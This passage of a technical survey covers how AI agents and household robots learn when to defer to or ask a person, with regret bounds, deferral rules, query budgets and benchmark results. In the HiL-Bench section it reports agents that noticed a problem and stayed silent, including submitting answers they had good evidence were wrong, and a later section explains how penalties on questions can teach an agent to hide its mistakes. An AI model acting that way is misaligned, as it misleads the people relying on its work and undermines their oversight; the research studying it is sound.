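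The agent needs both kinds of question. For T = 1,000,000, n = 1 and L = 1, ignoring other constants and logarithms, the random questions limit the number of errors to about 100 and the distance test limits the risk from each to 0.0001, so the total risk is about 0.01. Any of those 100 errors could be fatal without the distance test. If the agent relied on that test alone, it might err at every step, and a million errors with a risk of 0.0001 each would make catastrophe practically certain.

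In general, the algorithm's regret is at most of the order of

T^(−1/(2n+1))

and its number of questions at most of the order of

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

again ignoring constants and logarithms. As T grows, both the total regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero. The theorem also requires that situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. It can do without this condition if the policies satisfy a stricter limit on complexity, the Littlestone dimension, which even simple temperature thresholds fail.

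### The price of dimension

The bounds worsen quickly when a situation takes more numbers to describe. The table gives them for a million steps and L = 1.

| Numbers describing a situation | Errors | Cost of each | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

When each input consists of ten numbers, stored answers are so sparse that the agent has to treat distant ones as relevant, so each error can do great harm. The agent compensates by asking in 72% of steps, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe could still be as much as 52 percentage points below the mentor's under the theorem. A longer life helps very little, because bringing the regret bound back down to 0.01 would require T = 10^42, which at one decision a second is far longer than the age of the universe. The problem would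 be worse for camera images, which contain thousands of numbers.

These are upper limits for the worst case, and a robot in a real kitchen may do much better. The situations it meets might vary in only a few ways that matter, in which case n could be small, but the designer would need to know which ways those are.

Computation is another barrier, because the agent has to update a weight for each candidate policy and there can be up to (41/ε)^d of them. Here d is the VC dimension and ε is a tolerance, equal to 0.0001 in the one-number example. At that tolerance, there can be up to 410,000 candidates for d = 1 and about 10^56 for d = 10.

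### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

In the model so far, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, and the regret compares agent and mentor on the same sequence of situations. A robot in a home also has work to do, and its actions determine what it meets next. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent in such a setting could earn nearly as much reward as its mentor without resets, while asking questions on a vanishing share of steps. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if the agent goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven, the regret grows at every later step.

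The proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. They start from any algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions when it sees every answer. If the algorithm makes at most R(k) errors over k answers, a version that asks at random about k times in T steps makes at most (T/k) × R(k) errors on average. As before, adding the distance test turns this predictor into an agent that avoids catastrophe.

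The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and proves that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly the mentor's reward. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on them, and the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chance of ending up somewhere the mentor would not. If these chances add up to at most 0.03, the difference in where the agent ends up lowers its expected reward at any step by at most about 0.03 relative to the mentor's, and by at most about 0.03T over T steps. This requires local generalization to apply to the consequences of actions, so that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states.

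Both the lost reward and the number of questions are then of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

For a million steps, this is about 32,000 for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with recorded demonstrations could improve the bounds significantly, since the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space.

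The algorithm doesn't use reward. It learns to act as well as the mentor, whereas Mentee, the pessimistic agent and Kosoy's agent can all do better. This is a serious limitation for a reinforcement learner.

### The assumptions over a long life

Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows one policy throughout. Suppose the owner has often shown the robot how to make a sauce with peanuts, and then someone in the household develops a peanut allergy. Because the ingredients look the same, the robot finds a nearly identical case in memory and adds the peanuts without asking. The limit on the harm from an error no longer applies, because it relied on the stored answer being right. Random questions will lower the old policy's weight, but slowly. If the now-correct policy lost weight in 50 audited sauces before the allergy, it needs about 50 more audits afterwards to match the old policy's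 weight.

Restarting the algorithm every 90 days would clear out old answers, but an answer could still be out of date for up to 90 days. Under the 2024 bounds with n = 1, a robot that makes one decision a second for 16 hours a day would also ask about 4,400 questions a day. With Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian agents, the mentor's policy can depend on the whole history, so it can change over time, but the agent's list of policies must already contain one that describes the change.

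The distance measure also has to be right. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a measure that compares only sizes treats two very different cases as nearly the same. They reply that a better description of the spots would place them far apart, and that the agent doesn't need the description itself, only the distance to the nearest stored case. But the proof requires exact distances, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. In the CoinRun experiments, the agent's internal representation seemed to leave out the coin. A distance based on that representation would be close to zero for two screens that require different moves.

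The mentor must also answer every question before the agent acts. Under the 2024 bounds with n = 1, the robot would ask 100,000 questions in its first million steps, or 17 days of running 16 hours a day. If each answer took four seconds, its owner would spend more than six hours a day answering. The 2025 bounds reduce this to about two hours a day but give a weaker guarantee against catastrophe.

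When nobody is available to ask, the agent might do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow a policy it learned earlier or abstain. Abstaining is always safe but teaches it nothing. Following the policy is known to be good in the most familiar situation, but can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere. Their agent follows the policy only within a trusted region around that situation, and only where its experience hasn't shown the policy to be harmful. Its average regret per step goes to zero if situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, though the bound again worsens exponentially with dimension. They also prove that if every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero, because there is no safe place to start learning.

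In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider an agent that learns to imitate an expert, but whose environment responds differently to its actions after training. Their algorithm learns a stopping rule that seldom interrupts the agent in the training environment and keeps its regret low in the new one until it stops. It needs recordings of the expert in both environments, though those from the new one needn't include the expert's actions. The number of recordings needed doesn't grow with the length of the task. Both approaches depend on inaction being safe, which it isn't for a robot carrying a pan of boiling water across a kitchen.

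Finally, the agent has to know T in advance, because its query probability and distance threshold depend on it, but a lifelong learner has no such number. The standard remedy, which Plaut and colleagues mention in the 2025 paper, is to guess a value of T, run the algorithm for that long, then double the guess and start again. But the risks of successive runs add up. Under the 2024 bounds with n = 1, a first run of a million steps has a regret of at most 0.01, and the bound for each later run is 0.79 times the previous one. Over an endless life these bounds add up to about 0.05, which no longer shrinks to zero but might be acceptable. With n = 10 they add up to about 16, which guarantees nothing because a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

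## Learning to defer, and rationing a person's attention

The guarantees in the previous section assume a mentor who answers every question immediately and whose actions are worth copying. A household robot's owner makes mistakes, gets tired and goes out, and may have other devices to attend to. The robot should therefore defer a decision only if the owner is likely to do better by enough to justify the interruption.

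### From rejecting a case to handing it over

The simplest rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and worked out when they should refuse to guess, in papers of 1957 and 1970. A wrong reading costs 1 and a rejection costs d. If the machine's best guess is right with probability p, guessing costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should reject when

1 − p > d

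With d = 0.2, the system rejects every character for which its confidence is below 80%. The penalty d for rejecting a character is the same for every character, so the rule does not account for whether the person who receives the rejected characters can read them.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel brought the person into the calculation in 2018, under the name "learning to defer". If a person's mistake costs as much as the machine's, the machine should defer when

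its own chance of error > the person's chance of error + the cost of asking

Suppose the household robot sorts laundry, a ruined garment costs 1 and a question costs 0.05.

| Garment | Robot's chance of error | Owner's chance of error | Owner's chance plus cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wool jumper | 15% | 3% | 8% | Defer |
| Cotton shirt | 7% | 3% | 8% | Act alone |
| Scarf with no label | 25% | 30% | 35% | Act alone |

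Chow's rule would reject the scarf first, because the robot is least sure about it. But the owner knows even less about the scarf, so asking would make things worse.

The rule also affects what the robot should learn. Suppose half the laundry has care labels. The owner is right about 95% of labelled clothes but only 60% of unlabelled ones, and the robot's small network can learn one of two methods. Leaving out the cost of asking, the results are:

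| Method | Right on labelled clothes | Right on unlabelled clothes | Average alone | Average with the best deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 77.5% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 70% | 92.5% |

A designer who trains the network first and adds the deferral rule afterwards will choose method A. Training both together leads to method B, which is good at exactly the cases the owner finds hard. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) analyses the worst-case gap between the two approaches, and an experiment on classifying images suggests the gap is fairly general. It disappears if the network can learn the best answer for every garment. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains the network and the deferral rule separately, for cases with little data.

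Joint training needs a penalty that a network can learn from. Counting mistakes doesn't work, because a small change to the network's settings usually leaves the count the same. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead treat "defer" as one more label. For each training example, the penalty is

−ln(probability of the right label) − ln(probability of "defer")

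where the last term counts only if the person got that example right. The penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities are proportional to each label's chance of being right and, for "defer", to the person's chance of being right. For the jumper, these chances are 0.85 for a cold wash, 0.15 for a hot one and 0.97 for the owner. Dividing by their sum gives 43%, 8% and 49%, so the robot defers. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this training leads to the best deferral rule for the case where asking is free.

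### Deferring over time

These rules treat each decision separately, but delaying a request can change what happens next. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) uses past records to learn a model of how situations develop, then compares the long-term results of deferring to a person now with those of deferring one step later, taking later deferrals into account.

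Suppose the robot is heating milk, and the penalty is 2 for calling the owner and 20 if the milk boils over (these numbers are invented). If the robot waits a minute, there is a 70% chance that it won't need help. Otherwise it calls then, but in one out of three of those cases the milk has already boiled over. The average penalty for waiting is 0.3 × (2 + 20/3) = 2.6, so the robot should call now. If the penalty for a spill were only 6, the average penalty for waiting would be 1.2, and the robot should wait.

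A person's reliability also varies over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If a model had a specificity of 78% and otherwise did as well as the radiologists, it should defer to them in the early morning and stop by late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people labelling simple images who passed the official attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

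The method feeds the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers into the deferral rule. It consistently beat ordinary learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real people. In use, the system can learn whether the expert was right only on cases that it deferred and somebody later checked. Once it stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no evidence that the expert has recovered. In a home, when the question is what the owner wants, nobody else can check the answer, so the robot can detect tiredness only from inconsistent replies.

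Most of this research also assumes that the person never learns. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) shows that deferral is then no harder to learn than one extra action. With K ordinary actions and N candidate policies, the regret over T decisions is at most

√(8T(K + 1) ln N)

For a million decisions, two actions and ten policies, this is about 7,400, or 0.007 per decision. The assumption fails if the owner learns to work with the robot, or forgets how to wash wool because the robot always does it.

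### Deferring and being taught

A deferral settles one decision, while a teaching query is meant to improve later ones. In the laundry example, asking about the cotton shirt lowers the chance of error by 0.04 but carries a penalty of 0.05, so the robot shouldn't defer. But if the same shirt comes back every week and the robot remembers the answer, one question prevents an expected 2.08 errors over a year. A value-of-information calculation includes this future gain, but a deferral rule doesn't. Unlike a deferral, a teaching query can also wait until the evening.

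Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study a learner that buys an expert's answer and then corrects it. Suppose the robot's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4. A weather service charges 2 per forecast, and its forecasts are on average three degrees too high, with an average squared error of 1 once that bias is removed. If the robot uses the service's forecast unchanged, the expected squared error plus the fee is 9 + 1 + 2 = 12, so the robot shouldn't buy it. If the robot subtracts three degrees, the total falls to 3, which is better than the 4 from its own forecast.

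The robot can learn the correction only by buying forecasts, so it has to keep buying them even when the early purchases look like a waste. Montreuil and colleagues therefore add a confidence bonus, which favours asking an expert as long as, given the evidence so far, the expert's corrected answers could still be worth the price. They prove that regret then grows roughly like √T under certain assumptions about the errors. On four streams of test data, their method had lower costs than seven alternatives that used the experts' answers without correcting them. However, their learner finds out the true outcome after every round, whether or not it asked, and a robot that is learning what its owner wants usually doesn't get this information.

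### Agents that learn when to ask

Instead of deriving a rule, a designer can train an agent to decide when to ask. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, simulated a robot that helps people at home in runs of five or nine days, with 12 decision points a day. At each one, the robot can ask what the person is trying to do, ask which task needs help, or act on its best guess. A question costs c, and the rewards are:

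| Robot's choice | The question was needed | The question was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 − c | −c |
| Act alone | −1 | 1 |

If acting alone would be wrong with probability p, asking earns p − c on average and acting alone earns 1 − 2p. Taking each decision separately, the robot should ask when

p > (1 + c) / 3

With c = 0.2, the robot asks only if its chance of error exceeds 40%. Even with no penalty for asking, the threshold is a third, because the robot gets no credit for helping correctly after a needless question. If it earned 1 − c after every question, the threshold would be c/2, or 10%. Another version, based on learning to defer, has one penalty for asking and another for making an error without asking. Its threshold is the first penalty divided by the second, which is also 10% if the penalties are 0.2 and 2.

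Both trained versions gave accurate help while asking less often than agents that only followed prompts. They tended to ask a lot at first and less as they built up a record of the person. Some prompted agents asked so rarely that they acted on unresolved doubts. He and colleagues score agents by dividing the number of correct decisions by the total number of decisions and questions, so each question counts as much as a failure. An agent that is right 70% of the time without asking scores 0.70, and one that asks a question in 30% of cases must be right 91% of the time to match it.

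Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether language-model agents notice that they are missing something. They took 300 tasks, half of them software engineering and half database questions, and removed or blurred an average of 3.8 essential facts in each. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" might not define "quick". The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, who supplies a fact only if the question targets it. The Ask-F1 score combines precision, the share of questions that hit a missing fact, with recall, the share of missing facts that the agent asks about:

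Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five missing facts has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The table shows results on database tasks for models from early 2026, with three attempts at each task.

| Model | Solved with all facts supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
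| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |

On software tasks, the best of these four solved only 9.4% when it had to ask. The newer GPT-5.5 solved 32%, so the skill is improving quickly. Timing also mattered. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask before looking at the database, its recall dropped from 61% to 11%. Some agents also noticed a problem and said nothing. In eight of the 20 failures where Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted an answer that it had good evidence was wrong, even though the colleague was available.

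Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The agent earned 0.3 for each question that uncovered a missing fact and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned the share of missing facts it had found. With four missing facts, a question is worth asking if it has at least a 15% chance of uncovering one, so this reward encourages asking, while the one in PACT encourages acting alone. Precision and recall both improved, and the share of tasks solved also rose, although the reward didn't depend on solving tasks.

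Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions about software, and vice versa, though less than training in the same domain did. This suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps. But each test set had only 30 tasks, and both domains used the same kinds of gap and the same simulated colleague. The training also needs a list of what is missing, which nobody has for a robot in a home.

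In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, November 2026), a robot exploring unknown ground learned from 134 simulated missions when to alert its supervisor. The robot earned 1 for each step on which it explored new ground and lost 1 otherwise. An alert that led to help and then to progress earned at least 6. The robot's network also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much the supervisor's help would achieve.

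Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its identifications of objects. The comparison rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Measure | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
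| Alerts that led to help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned rule led to more exploration with fewer interruptions, even though the robot had trained only in simulation. People's trust in the robot didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Workload was highest with no alerts, because people then had to keep watching the robot, so a robot that never asks saves its owner effort only if it can safely be left unwatched.

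### What an interruption costs

Research on robots that hand over control often measures a person's burden as

number of interruptions × (time to switch attention + length of each intervention)

Switching between tasks can take a person longer than answering the questions. At four seconds each, 80 questions a day take a little over five minutes to answer, as calculated earlier. If the owner also needs a minute after each interruption to return to what they were doing, asking the questions separately takes about 85 minutes a day, while asking them all in one evening session takes just over six. The learner should therefore group questions that can wait.

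The switching time can also reverse a comparison between two methods. In the ring-threading test described earlier, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person 84 times, for 4,153 actions in total. When the person chose the timing, they stepped in 124 times, for 1,705 actions in total. ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch takes longer than about 61 actions.

Questions can tire people as well as take up their time. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a measure of this burden, in which another language model scores each question from 1 to 3. A question scores higher if it is hard to read or not worth asking, for instance because the user has already given the answer. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of their clear judgements the conversation with the higher burden score was the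 more tiring one. Whether the questions were worth asking predicted the more tiring conversation almost as well by itself (74%), while the number of words in them was little better than chance (57%).

People answer less reliably when they are tired, so asking an unimportant question in the morning can worsen the answer to a more important one in the evening. People may also start to ignore a robot that often interrupts them unnecessarily, and then miss an important alert.

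### A price or a cap

With a limited query budget, the robot should ask a question only when the answer is worth more than the answer to the least valuable question that would still fit within the budget. Economists call this threshold the budget's shadow price, which equals the gain from being allowed one more question.

Suppose that a robot has 200 moments a day when an answer would be worth something, and that 200e^(−λ) of those answers are worth more than λ. If it can ask ten questions a day, it should ask only when the answer is worth more than ln 20, or 3.0, which is the shadow price of a question. The ten best questions are worth 40 in total, compared with ten for ten chosen at random. With a budget of 20 questions, the shadow price falls to 2.3. If the owner would accept any question worth more than 2, both budgets are too small, and the robot should ask about 27 a day. If a day has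 400 of these moments instead of 200, the shadow price for a budget of ten rises to 3.7.

The robot doesn't know in advance which questions will come up that day, but it can raise the minimum value a question must have when it is using up its budget too fast and lower it when it is asking less than it could. The adjustable uncertainty threshold described earlier works the same way, but with uncertainty instead of value. A hard cap is simpler but riskier, because a robot that uses its last question on towels at noon can't ask about the boiling water at six. The designer can exempt certain questions from the cap, as Zhang and colleagues did for confirmations that a company's rules required.

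They tested caps on eight language models in four customer-service settings with simulated customers, where agents without a cap asked 2.84 questions per conversation.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task reward (points out of 100) | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

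The capped agents kept 86% to 94% of their total reward, but much of that total came from conversations that needed no questions, so the last column is a better guide to what is lost by capping questions. Questions beyond the third gained only 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. A user who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit is better off with a cap, so two points is in effect a measured shadow price of attention. Just telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention they used by only 16%.

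The best cap on questions depends on how well an agent asks. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the penalty for each unit of attention was three points, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. In a research task where the simulated user held between two and 20 clues, caps of one to eight questions reduced the attention penalty by only 16% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points.

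Even with a cap, the agent must choose which questions to ask. Zhang and colleagues had the agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and its own findings. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward, and it removed 20% of the least useful questions but only 5% of the most useful. The same check without the record made the agents worse. For a lifelong learner, a searchable record of past answers may therefore save more of the owner's time than a better trigger for asking.

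### Many agents and one person

When several agents share one person, their questions form a queue. Suppose each question takes the person 64 seconds on average, including the time to switch to it, and each agent asks ten an hour at random times. Under the standard queueing formula, with one agent, a question waits 14 seconds on average before the person turns to it. With five agents, it waits eight and a half minutes. With six, questions arrive faster than the person can answer them, and the queue keeps growing.

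Companies already have to manage such queues. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites an internal study at Anthropic in which employees deal with competing requests from agents and build tools to sort them. It also describes customer-service agents at the booking company OpenTable, whose rules for passing a case to staff can change when the company is short-staffed. In laboratory tests on HiL-Bench, where tasks had 3.8 missing facts on average, GPT-5.3-Codex asked between 1.0 and 1.5 questions per task and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 4.6. These tasks contained gaps by design, so agents in ordinary use probably ask less often.

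Wang and colleagues' paper, also from October 2026, models agents that each lack one fact. In each period, an agent can search its records, do other work that doesn't depend on the fact, or wait, and it may have a question pending at the same time. The person is available with probability a in each period and answers at most one question. If two agents have nothing left to do but wait for an answer, the one served later waits an extra 1/a periods on average. The price of sharing the person is therefore

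(the smaller of the two costs of delay per period) / a

If the person is available half the time and the delays cost 4 and 1 per period, the price is 2.

No ranking that scores each question separately is always best. In one example, task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the fact it needs. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance. The person should answer A first. But if a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third task.

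The paper's policy estimates future costs from the best solutions for single tasks and pairs of tasks. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the minimum and 18% below that of always asking about the most urgent task. Compared with treating each task as if it had its own person, the policy saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. In a test with language-model agents, it saved 11.2% when the person was rarely available and searches were costly, but the saving varied widely across only ten runs. The policy saved nothing when the person was always available and searches were costly.

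Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. Letting agents withdraw a question once they find the answer themselves lowers the total cost but can lead people to answer more questions. A low number of questions is therefore weak evidence that agents are using people's time well.

In the model, a late answer is as good as a prompt one, apart from a penalty for waiting. This is reasonable for a question about a purchase order, but an answer about a hot pan may come too late to help. If the owner answers in time with probability a, the expected gain from asking is multiplied by a, while the interruption may burden the owner just as much. The robot also needs a safe default for when no answer comes. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated tests of their rule, supervisors always responded at once, though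 the researchers note that real ones may delay or ignore alerts.

A learner must not treat silence as consent. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that take the initiative, recommends keeping a record of permissions that changes only when the user explicitly grants or withdraws one. Under this scheme, if a robot asked whether it could throw out some old papers and got no reply, it would keep them.

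### When a penalty teaches silence

A penalty on questions applies every time the agent asks, but the cost of not asking appears only when somebody notices the mistake. In the PACT experiments, the simulator revealed every missed question. Suppose instead that the owner notices only a share d of the robot's mistakes, and that the robot counts the rest as successes. Acting alone then seems to earn 1 − 2dp instead of 1 − 2p, and the threshold for asking becomes

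p > (1 + c) / (1 + 2d)

With c = 0.2, the robot starts asking at a 40% chance of error if the owner notices every mistake, 60% if the owner notices half, and 80% if the owner notices a quarter. If the owner notices one in ten or fewer, the robot never asks.

The effect reinforces itself because a robot that asks less finds out less about its mistakes, and so has less reason to ask. As with the weather forecasts, early questions may also look worthless because the robot hasn't yet learned to use the answers. A penalty for unanswered questions would be worse, since it would teach the robot not to call for help when its owner is busy, even in an emergency. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by rewarding an unanswered alert if the robot really was stuck.

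A designer needs to count the questions an agent should have asked, as the recall half of Ask-F1 does, because measuring only the quality of the questions it did ask hides the ones it missed. In a shopping task, Zhang and colleagues withheld an average of 7.1 requirements from each request, and even agents with no cap on questions discovered only 31% of them. The memory check lowered this share by 2.9 points because it treated options listed on product pages as things the customer had asked for. When the researchers required a justification for each blocked question, most of the loss disappeared and the reward rose by 5.2 points on the three models they tested. The change didn't help in retail support.

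Several of the methods above counteract the bias. The confidence bonus keeps the agent asking until it has enough evidence that answers aren't worth asking for. Rewarding questions that uncover missing information, as in the training on HiL-Bench, works when the designer knows what is missing. A cap on the number of questions limits the burden on the person without rewarding the agent for asking fewer than the cap allows.

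Random audits are the most general remedy, because they reveal mistakes that neither the robot nor its owner has noticed. Suppose the robot audits one in 100 of the decisions it makes alone and learns only from the audited results, reweighted as in label-efficient prediction. Its estimate of the reward for acting alone is then right on average, no matter how few mistakes the owner notices, and the threshold returns to 40%. But the estimate is noisy. If a kind of decision comes up ten times a day, the first audit happens after ten days on average, so the robot should keep asking about such decisions until it has enough audits to justify stopping.
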